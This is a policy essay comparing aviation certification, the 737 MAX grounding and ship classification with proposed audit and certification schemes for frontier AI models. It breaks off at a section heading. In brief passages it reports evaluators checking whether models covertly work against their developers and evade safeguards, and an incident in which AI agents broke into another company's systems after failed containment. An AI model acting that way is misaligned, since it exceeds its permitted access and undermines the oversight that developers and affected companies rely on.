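# Compute providers, cloud terms of service, procurement rules and insurance as ways to enforce AI safety standards

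## How aviation attaches consequences to a missing safety certificate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and most developers rent at least some of these from compute providers, which own the chips and the data centres that house them. The few largest compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers.

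A compute provider can close the account of a developer that rents from it under its terms of service. These terms are the contract a cloud customer accepts, and they include an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. A government can decline to buy the developer's model, and an insurer can decline to cover the developer or the businesses that build on its products. Each is a gatekeeper, meaning it can withhold something the developer needs. A gatekeeper can refuse for any commercial or political reason, whether or not it relates to safety.

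To use that power for safety, gatekeepers would need something they could check and rely on. The obvious candidate is a certificate from a recognised body confirming that a model or developer meets a stated safety standard. Neither American nor European Union law requires developers to have one before releasing a frontier model, although lawmakers have begun to write audit and disclosure duties. A developer can therefore deploy an uncertified frontier model without any automatic consequence.

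An airliner without a valid safety certificate cannot lawfully fly, and its owner will struggle to insure, lease or sell it.

### The certificates and the contracts that refer to them

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in stages. As the National Academies explain, a type certificate covers a design, a production certificate covers a manufacturer's ability to build to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. An airline also needs an operating certificate.

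The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (section 44704) requires the FAA Administrator to issue a type certificate on finding that a product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. An unapproved design brings no penalty in itself, but an airliner ordinarily gets its airworthiness certificate by matching an approved design. Aircraft lessors use the same benchmark. One delivery condition that HSE, a Moscow university, quotes from real leases is that the aircraft "conform to type design".

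The main prohibition, in section 44711 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibitions and exemption*), bars anyone from flying a civil aircraft in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate or in violation of the certificate's terms. The ban applies only to flying, so an owner may keep an uncertified aircraft in a hangar indefinitely.

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed at Chicago in December 1944 and which entered into force in April 1947, extends the rule to international flights. Article 31 of the official text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), requires every aircraft in international navigation to have an airworthiness certificate that its state of registration has issued or accepted as valid. Under Article 33, other member states must recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the minimum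 standards set under the convention, which for airworthiness are in Annex 8. An aircraft that fell short of an international standard at certification must have a full list of the shortfalls on its certificate, and it may enter another country only with that country's permission. Article 16, which PacLII's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) also reproduces, allows officials to search a foreign aircraft on landing or departure and inspect its papers. The convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft.

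Private contracts add their own consequences when a certificate lapses. The sample wording in BWI's *AVAC 1001 Aircraft Policy* (2024), for American light aircraft, extends liability cover to a borrowed substitute aircraft only if it has a standard airworthiness certificate. Lessors require certification to stay valid throughout the lease. A clause in Law Insider's contract database, under *Maintenance and Records*, obliges the lessee to keep the aircraft "currently certified and completely airworthy" at its own expense. In the European Union, an airworthiness certificate is valid only with a current airworthiness review certificate, which normally lasts a year. A lease clause reproduced in Sassofia (2017) therefore requires the aircraft to be maintained well enough to keep the review certificate valid.

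Section 44711 also forbids anyone to operate as an air carrier without an operating certificate. Lessors repeat the requirement in their contracts, as in the promise to remain a certificated air carrier in Law Insider's *Common use of COVENANTS OF LESSEE Clause in Contracts*. For airlines, the industry has also added its own standard, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), launched in 2003. The audit was voluntary at first, FlightGlobal reported, but IATA later decided to make it a condition of membership. Members approved the change over protests, mainly from African carriers, according to Aviation Week's *IATA makes IOSA certification condition for membership*. Payload Asia's *100% of IATA carriers meet IOSA safety audit* (2009) reported that all 224 member airlines, with 93 per cent of scheduled international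 traffic, were on the audit's registry by March 2009. IATA has enforced the condition at least once, as the headline of FlightGlobal's *Global airline trade body IATA kicks out six carriers* indicates.

The threat of expulsion from a trade body matters less commercially than other airlines' reliance on the audit. The audit is a condition of joining the three global airline alliances, according to aviation.travel's *IATA Operational Safety Audit at World Safety and Operations Conference*, and IATA (2026) describes it as the established standard for codeshares (one airline selling seats on another's flights), charters and leases that include a crew. That helps to explain why 94 of the 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026 were not IATA members.

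Some faults are found only after an aircraft has been certified. To address them, the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of a given type, sometimes before the next flight. An operator that ignores a directive breaks the law even if its certificate is otherwise in order.

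Leases turn directives into contractual duties. *Aircraft operating leasing* (Hanley, 2011) includes a full sample agreement, whose definition of a directive includes any requirement of the FAA, EASA or the local authority that applies to the aircraft. The agreement requires outside repair shops to have an FAA or EASA certificate, and the airline to send the lessor a report on the aircraft within five days of the end of each month. The airline also pays additional rent as it flies. The lessor pays some of that money back when the airline completes a major overhaul, but only if the airline is not in default at the time, so a lessor that detects a breach already holds money the airline wants.

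Insurers attach the heaviest consequence. The *London Aircraft Insurance Policy*, a standard form also known as AVN1C, requires insurers to pay only if the insured complies with all airworthiness orders that any competent authority issues on the safe operation of the aircraft, the aircraft is airworthy at the start of each flight, and the logbooks are up to date and available to the insurers on request. One policy on this form covered a single L-410 aircraft, used for flight calibration, from November 2020 to October 2021, with a limit of seven million special drawing rights (a unit of account based on major currencies) for damage to third parties. If the operator had not complied with an airworthiness order, it could have had to pay for all of that damage itself.

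AVN1C shows how an insurer can make its cover depend on compliance with a regulator's orders, but it does not prove that every airline policy does so in the same terms. The form is used mainly for private and light commercial flying, and airlines generally insure on other wordings. *General Aviation insurance* (2015), a briefing by the law firm HFW, explains that the London market published a replacement for AVN1C in August 2014.

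### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified when two of the planes crashed. On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air fell into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

On 13 March the FAA issued an emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). New evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking showed similarities between the two flights, and the Acting Administrator judged that the possibility of a shared cause was enough to declare an emergency. The order left the aircraft's certificates in place but prohibited American operators from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in American territory. Aircraft already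 in the air could continue to their next planned landing but then had to stay there. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, testing or repair.

The fines were modest, at up to $13,333 per flight for a small business and $1,466 for a pilot. The serious threat to an airline was losing its operating certificate, and with it the whole business. An operator insured on AVN1C terms that flew despite the order would also have broken a condition of its cover. One government decision thus changed the position under many private contracts without any renegotiation. It also set off another kind of claim, because manufacturers and their suppliers can buy grounding liability insurance, which Browne Jacobson's *Aviation policy wordings* describes as cover for the loss of use of aircraft withdrawn from flight.

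The American regulator was among the last to act. EASA and at least 42 countries had already grounded the aircraft, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, and Boeing, still professing confidence in the design, recommended a worldwide suspension. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat from the agency's earlier reassurances. Reints (2019), in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, reported that President Trump announced it personally. Under the Chicago system, other countries were expected to trust the American approval, but they kept control of their own airspace. Article 9 lets a state restrict flying over its territory with immediate effect in an emergency or for public safety, so long as it does not discriminate by nationality. Dozens of regulators could stop relying on the FAA within days, whatever legal ground each chose.

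The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and returned the aircraft to ordinary regulation in stages, as its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) sets out. An airworthiness directive required corrective action on American-registered aircraft that the FAA had already certified before they could fly again. For foreign-registered aircraft, the agency relied on Article 33 and Annex 8, and would restrict access to American airspace if the country of registration did not require the amended design or something equally safe. Airlines also had to retrain pilots and complete maintenance.

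The case exposed a weakness at the start of the chain. American law allows the FAA to delegate inspection, testing and the issuing of certificates to qualified private individuals, and Boeing's own employees did much of this work on the agency's behalf. The arrangement can be defended on practical grounds, since the manufacturer has engineers and data that a regulator cannot match, but it leaves the regulator dependent on what the manufacturer chooses to disclose. Both accidents involved flight-control software, known as MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

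Two of the repairs address the decision-makers rather than the aircraft. When the MAX returned, the FAA kept sole authority to issue airworthiness certificates for every new MAX built since the grounding. Section 44711 already barred former flight inspectors from representing a company before the FAA for two years, and in December 2020 Congress extended the bar to former staff who had been responsible for certifying a manufacturer's designs. The extension makes officials less likely to go easy on a future employer, though it does not change delegation itself.

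### Five parts of a working structure

A system meant to work for another technology as certificates do for aircraft needs a standard, a way to detect breaches, someone to rule on them, a sanction that offenders cannot easily avoid, and an appeal process.

The standard has to exist before the dispute, in a form that manufacturers can design to. A country that departs from an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, the body set up by the Chicago Convention, which then informs the other countries. A new airworthiness standard applies only to aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted to the authorities at least three years after its adoption. This gives manufacturers time to adapt but leaves older designs in service.

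Checking documents takes much less work than examining the aircraft or airline they cover. An official on the tarmac can see in minutes whether a certificate is current, but both Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed would have passed that check on the morning of the crash. Longer checklists do not solve the problem. In 2025 IATA carried out 229 audits under a newer model that concentrates on each airline's main risks. IATA reports that these audits found, on average, twice as many failings as conventional audits while covering fewer standards.

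Someone must then have the authority to act on incomplete evidence. Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell issued the MAX order in his own name, based on a suspicion that investigators had yet to confirm. The case is also a reason to give more than one regulator this authority. The FAA was badly placed to reverse itself because it had approved the aircraft and defended it in public, and the pressure to act came from authorities that had no such record to protect.

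The sanction for a missing safety certificate is hard to avoid, largely because an airliner has to land at airports to earn money, and officials there can ask for its documents. An owner can move the aircraft to another country's register, but Article 33 requires other countries to recognise the new certificate only if the requirements behind it meet the international minimum. Software has no exact equivalent of an airport, but the closest is the data centre it runs on, which is why compute providers attract so much interest as gatekeepers.

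The last part is appeal. Anyone with a substantial interest in the MAX order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. Pilots and airlines that lose a certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA. Those affected by private decisions have much less recourse. Under AVN1C, disputes go to arbitration in London, but either side may cancel the policy on ten days' notice without giving a reason. In Hanley's sample lease, the lessor may bar a repair shop for "a valid business reason", and the airline can ask only for a good-faith consultation. A company that loses a contract this way may have no one to appeal to, which matters far more if it cannot replace the contract.

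### How far the private consequences depend on the public certificate

Judging by these contracts, insurers and lessors could not police a technology by themselves. The contracts repeat the regulator's conclusions almost word for word. The lessor in Hanley's agreement requires the airline to keep the aircraft certified, but avoids giving a technical opinion of its own by expressly disclaiming any warranty of the aircraft's airworthiness or design.

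That reliance means a regulator's mistakes carry over into the private contracts. The MAX remained certified in the United States for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. An airline that flew it with current papers and had carried out every directive was meeting the kind of certification requirement found in the leases quoted here. The contracts could add to the consequences of a decision to ground the aircraft, but they were poorly suited to bringing one about.

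One objection to this view is that AVN1C requires the aircraft to be airworthy at every take-off as well as compliant with official orders, so an insurer could in principle refuse a claim on a fully certified aircraft. This requirement does go beyond certification, but it normally matters after a loss, when the insurer is deciding whether to pay. Another objection is that some airlines abroad stopped flying the MAX, and Boeing called for a suspension, without waiting for the FAA. But they did so after 346 deaths, under intense publicity and while regulators were closing their airspace, so it is hard to credit private judgement alone.

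IOSA is the strongest counterexample, a private audit that does more than repeat what a government has already found. Airlines wrote its 916 standards through their own association, and regulators on several continents now choose to rely on it. The FAA uses the audit when it approves foreign codeshare partners, and EASA uses it when it authorises airlines from outside the EU. The association credits the programme with improving safety, and in 2025 registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for other airlines. Those figures come from the body that runs the audit, and they don't separate the audit's effect from the possibility that the airlines seeking it were already safer.

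Private enforcement in aviation still depends on governments. To join IATA, an airline must hold a valid Air Operator Certificate from its government as well as an audit registration (IATA, 2026). Airlines must also have insurance to operate, so they cannot escape an insurer's safety conditions by going without. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) makes licensed airlines declare the details of their liability policies on a form, and lying on the form is punishable by up to two years in prison.

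So the claim holds firmly for insurance and leasing but only partly for the industry audit, which can raise a standard above the legal minimum but has never had to replace that minimum. Shipping is a harder test of the claim because private societies do much of the certifying. For frontier AI, it matters whether official certification comes before private enforcement. A compute provider or insurer that wanted to copy an aircraft lessor today would have no official finding to write into its contract. It would have to judge the model's safety itself, which aviation's private gatekeepers mostly avoid doing.

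## Which frontier AI audits and standards could serve as a certificate

A frontier AI certificate that a compute provider or insurer could rely on would have to name its issuer and the model it covers, show whether it is still current, and give a yes-or-no result against a published standard. Lawmakers and standards bodies have produced several candidates since 2023. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, comes closest to a yes-or-no result today, but it covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. Most of the others produce secret findings, promises, or reports that the provider or insurer would have to interpret.

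### Federal review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A participating developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

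The order formalised an existing practice. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, as EY noted.

Neither arrangement gives a gatekeeper a certificate. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The designation also measures capability rather than safety, since a covered model is one with unusually strong cyber skills. Another part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models for their own defence, so a compute provider could hardly treat the label as a reason to refuse service. The provider might not even learn of the label, because the benchmark is classified and the order provides for agencies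 to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA Director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation also objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The assessments would be more credible because these centres do not depend on developers' money. But a gatekeeper could rely on them only if the agencies published the results and the tests covered more than cyber capability.

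### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so Google is the only one of the three big cloud providers to have signed.

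The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

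After a later meeting, on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors would therefore be due a month before the standards for the controls they are to audit. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards.

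Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who may audit, what counts as independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but her point holds because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

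OpenAI's first agreements under the accord are with four outside evaluators. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get unusually deep access, including source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and conversations with the engineers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

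This work may uncover more than a conventional audit would. But the evaluators are investigating different questions, and the reported plans don't call for any of them to declare a model fit for release. So a cloud company's lawyers would have to read the reports and draw their own conclusion.

One of the executive orders that accompanied the accord, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", mainly changes vocabulary. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and calls for draft legislation within 60 days to define the term. A definition could affect which companies a later law covers, but the order contains no safety test.

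### State laws and the step from disclosure to audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they assess and manage serious risks, and must report incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the independent verification that Illinois has added. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a gatekeeper could therefore easily notice a missing document but would have no outside finding to rely on.

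Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the results.

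The audit's weakness is that it checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects the framework must cover, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's internal use of its models, but the developer writes the commitments. A company that promised little and kept its promises would get a cleaner audit than one that promised a lot and missed a deadline. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, must all meet minimum standards set by the FAA.

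A gatekeeper such as an insurer could still make use of the Illinois audit by deciding for itself which commitments a framework must contain, asking for the unredacted report and treating a serious failing as grounds for refusal. Its refusal might well matter more than the state's fines. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue.

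California has also moved to regulate AI auditing. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a version of the state's SB 813 that shielded developers from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in July that the bill had failed for the session, but the governor reportedly signed it in September. The signed law may differ from the version Weil criticised. AB 1405, as passed by the State Assembly in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. In October, Crowell & Moring described new California laws as creating "an AI auditor validation process". Vetting auditors would address part of Desai's complaint, though an approved auditor could still issue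 a report that reaches no verdict on the model.

### European enforcement powers and ISO/IEC 42001

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more direct power over frontier models than any of the American measures. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework and sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In many cases they must also bring in external evaluators.

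The European Commission publishes the list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so anyone can check whether a developer has signed. However, developers who sign are only promising to follow certain processes, and their detailed model reports go to the AI Office rather than to customers. Signing is also optional. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

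Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. A compute provider's contracts could require developers to comply with these requests, much as aircraft leases require compliance with airworthiness directives. The provider could not treat a lack of Commission action as a sign that a model had passed review, because under the EU AI Act the AI Office does not approve general-purpose models before release.

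Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation that two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, choose controls and review whether they work. An outside certification body then inspects the company and decides whether to grant the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, and national accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. A buyer can confirm that a certificate is valid and see which parts of the company it covers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held one.

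ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities and no minimum performance for its safeguards. A developer with excellent procedures could therefore hold a certificate while releasing a model that gives effective help with a cyberattack. The certificate is a reasonable minimum for a government buyer to require, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which frontier models may run.

### How independent verification organisations would work

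An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet safety outcomes the government sets, such as keeping a particular risk below a certain level. IVOs design the technical tests and compete to certify developers, and the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that does the job badly. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

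Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in a statute soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists and revise their tests as models change. The process appeals to gatekeepers because it ends in a certification decision by a body whose licence they can check.

Several governments are exploring the model. Connecticut has gone furthest, according to Weil, with a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not give it complete immunity. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Baeza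 Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill was introduced in July, and it is still before Congress. Its audits would help a compute provider only if someone also published the outcomes.

### The dispute over who pays the verifier

Weil objects that developers in these schemes would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for one that is. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. On this view, competition between IVOs would lower standards, not improve them as supporters expect. A liability shield would add to the problem, because developers would have reason to do only what was needed to earn it, even where further cheap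 precautions would reduce risk.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO that passes developers too easily. Weil answers that spotting leniency requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, he argues, it would have much less reason to outsource verification.

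He is right that a regulator still needs its own expertise under licensing, but he overstates how much. It could retest a sample of certified models, compare how often each IVO's clients fail their assessments, and investigate after incidents. That is less work than designing and running every test. The FAA's delegation to Boeing supports both sides, since the agency became dependent on the company but could take work back once it had cause.

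The other reply, which Weil calls supporters' favourite, is the example of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, and its mark remains trusted. Weil points out that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests because they lost money when buildings burned. He thinks payment by manufacturers works today because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a reliable mark. Much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on strangers, such as a company hit by a cyberattack from an AI agent it never bought or used, so customers put less pressure on the verifier to be strict.

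Weil's remedy is compulsory liability insurance, with insurers doing the verifying because they would pay for mistakes. That would strengthen the incentive to verify carefully when an insurer can cover the losses. For extreme catastrophes, Weil concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, since the losses would exceed anything it could pay, and he calls for continued public oversight of those risks. Those same risks are a large part of the reason for certifying frontier models. A more direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A regulator could assign the verifier and collect the fee itself, which would remove the reward for leniency while leaving the testing in private hands.

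### What a test result covers

Even an honest verifier has to decide exactly what it is certifying. The product a customer uses combines a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) with safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and often with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. A developer can change any of these without changing the product's name. Further training may make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Switching off a filter can give customers access to abilities that it blocked during testing, and a new tool can let the model carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.

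A certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the weights to identify the version the verifier examined. The fingerprint would not show which filters and tools were running alongside the weights on a given day. If a developer releases the weights publicly, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model or run it without the original safeguards, and the developer cannot recall every copy.

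Reassuring test results are harder to interpret than alarming ones. Testers who get a model to write working attack code have shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't get it to do so with the time and tools they had. Someone with better methods may succeed with the same model a month later. Aviation relies on airworthiness directives to correct faults that testing missed.

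Retesting after every small update would be impractical, so existing schemes and proposals tie reassessment to specific events or a fixed schedule. SB 315 requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Weil suggests that insurers reassess a developer after a new frontier training run, a public release of previously private weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those already evaluated, and handle ordinary updates through monitoring. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, involves retesting every quarter, as Desai notes. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept to a fixed schedule, but a dangerous change made the day after a test may go unnoticed until the next one. Event-based triggers respond faster, but someone has to decide when a modification is substantial, and the developer usually knows about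 the modification first.

A certificate tied to release would also miss harm that occurs before it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Weil traces the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment. A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. The Illinois law is better suited to such cases because it requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, and an auditor can check those commitments before public release.

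### Which candidates give a clear pass or fail

| Candidate | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What results | Clear pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, in a classified benchmark | Federal agencies; the NSA Director decides | A designation based on cyber capability | No. It measures capability, not safety |
| White House accord | The signatories | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Reports to a board committee; some evaluators also publish | No |
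| New York's RAISE Act | The state sets the topics; the developer writes the commitments | No required outside auditor | Public disclosures and incident reports | No. A gatekeeper can check only whether the documents exist |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state sets the topics; the developer writes the commitments | An independent auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | A public summary and redacted report | Partly. It tests compliance with the developer's own framework |
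| California SB 813, as Weil described it | A private body accredited by the attorney general | The accredited body | Certification carrying a liability shield | Yes in design, but the final law may differ |
| California AB 1405, as passed by the Assembly in 2025 | The state, for auditors | A state agency enrols auditors | A list of enrolled auditors | No. It covers auditors, not models |
| Connecticut's IVO pilot | The state sets outcomes; IVOs set the tests | Up to five approved IVOs | Certification that helps in court | Yes in design |
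| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal government and licensed IVOs | A licensed IVO the developer hires | An audit report to federal overseers | Not necessarily |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU law, with a code drafted by experts | The developer and external evaluators; the AI Office can step in | Model reports to the AI Office; a public list of signatories | No pass. An order to withdraw a model would be a clear fail |
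| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC | An accredited certification body | A certificate, normally for three years | Yes for the company's management of AI; no for the model |

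## Private enforcement of a shared standard in shipping and card payments

In shipping and card payments, unlike in aviation, private bodies write much of the standard and do most of the inspecting. These industries are therefore closer than aviation to the situation a compute provider or insurer faces with a frontier model today.

### How a ship gets its class

A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery and inspects ships against them. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". Marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London began classification in the 1760s because they wanted an independent opinion of the ships that owners asked them to insure. More than 50 organisations now offer some form of classification, according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS).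 IACS members class over 90 per cent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

Each society publishes its own rules, subject to minimum requirements that IACS members agree on. The Safety of Life at Sea Convention requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a society that its flag state (the country of registration) recognises, or national standards that are equally safe. Many flag states lack the staff to inspect ships worldwide, so they authorise the same societies to check compliance with the law on their behalf.

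The members' dominance led the European Commission to open an antitrust investigation. The Commission was concerned that IACS kept other societies from joining or from influencing its standards, and in 2009 it accepted the promises IACS made in *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*.

Surveyors examine each ship on a five-year cycle. An annual survey may take only a few hours, while the special survey at the end of the cycle can take weeks and may include ultrasonic measurement of the steel. Surveyors check selected parts, and between visits the society depends on the owner to report damage. IACS therefore says that a class certificate confirms only that the ship complies with the society's rules and does not warrant its safety or seaworthiness.

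### What happens when a ship loses its class

A classification society can suspend a ship's class without proving that the ship is dangerous. For example, if the certificate's anniversary date is 15 April, the owner can complete the annual survey between 16 January and 15 July, and class is suspended automatically if the survey isn't complete by then. A society can also suspend class if the owner misses a repair deadline or fails to request a survey after finding damage. It withdraws class once a suspension has lasted more than six months.

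The society then informs the owner, the flag state and any insurers that have asked to be told. It also publishes the change on its website and passes it to Equasis, a public database of ships. The flag state generally responds by invalidating the ship's construction and equipment certificates. Societies can be slow to notice a lapse because, as IACS acknowledges, they record survey dates but don't systematically monitor them.

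A ship that loses its class can also lose its liability insurance. Most large shipowners insure against claims for pollution, injury and damage through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that the shipowners own. Gard's *Conditions of cover*, the rules of a large Norwegian club, require each ship to stay in class with a society the club approves, normally an IACS member. Cover ends automatically if the ship loses its class or the society suspends its class, unless the club decides otherwise. Britannia P&I's *P&I (Class 3)* imposes a similar duty, which the club's board can waive.

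Gard can refuse a claim that arose while the ship lacked a required certificate, even if the missing certificate had nothing to do with the accident. This means Gard doesn't have to argue about what caused the accident, but the rule could punish an owner heavily for a lapse in paperwork. However, Gard cannot use the rule to deny cover if the ship has all its certificates and the crew causes an accident by breaking the safety rules those certificates cover.

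Insurance on the ship itself can end too. Bundock's *Institute Voyage Clauses Hulls 1995* reproduces a clause that ends the insurers' liability from the date an owner breaches its class duties. If the ship is at sea, cover continues until it reaches the next port, much as the FAA let 737 MAX aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

Banks and charterers also press shipowners to keep their ships in class. Maritime Page, a trade website, describes an unclassed ship as generally impossible to finance or charter. A bank that has lent against a ship needs it to stay insured, because a sinking could otherwise wipe out the security for the loan. Shelltime 4, a standard contract for chartering tankers, requires the ship to be in class with an IACS member.

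Port inspectors make the chain hard to avoid. Under regional agreements such as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, they board foreign ships, check their certificates and can detain a ship until the owner repairs serious defects. They can ban repeat offenders from the region's ports. They also publish how often each classification society's failings lead to detentions.

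### Two classed tankers that sank

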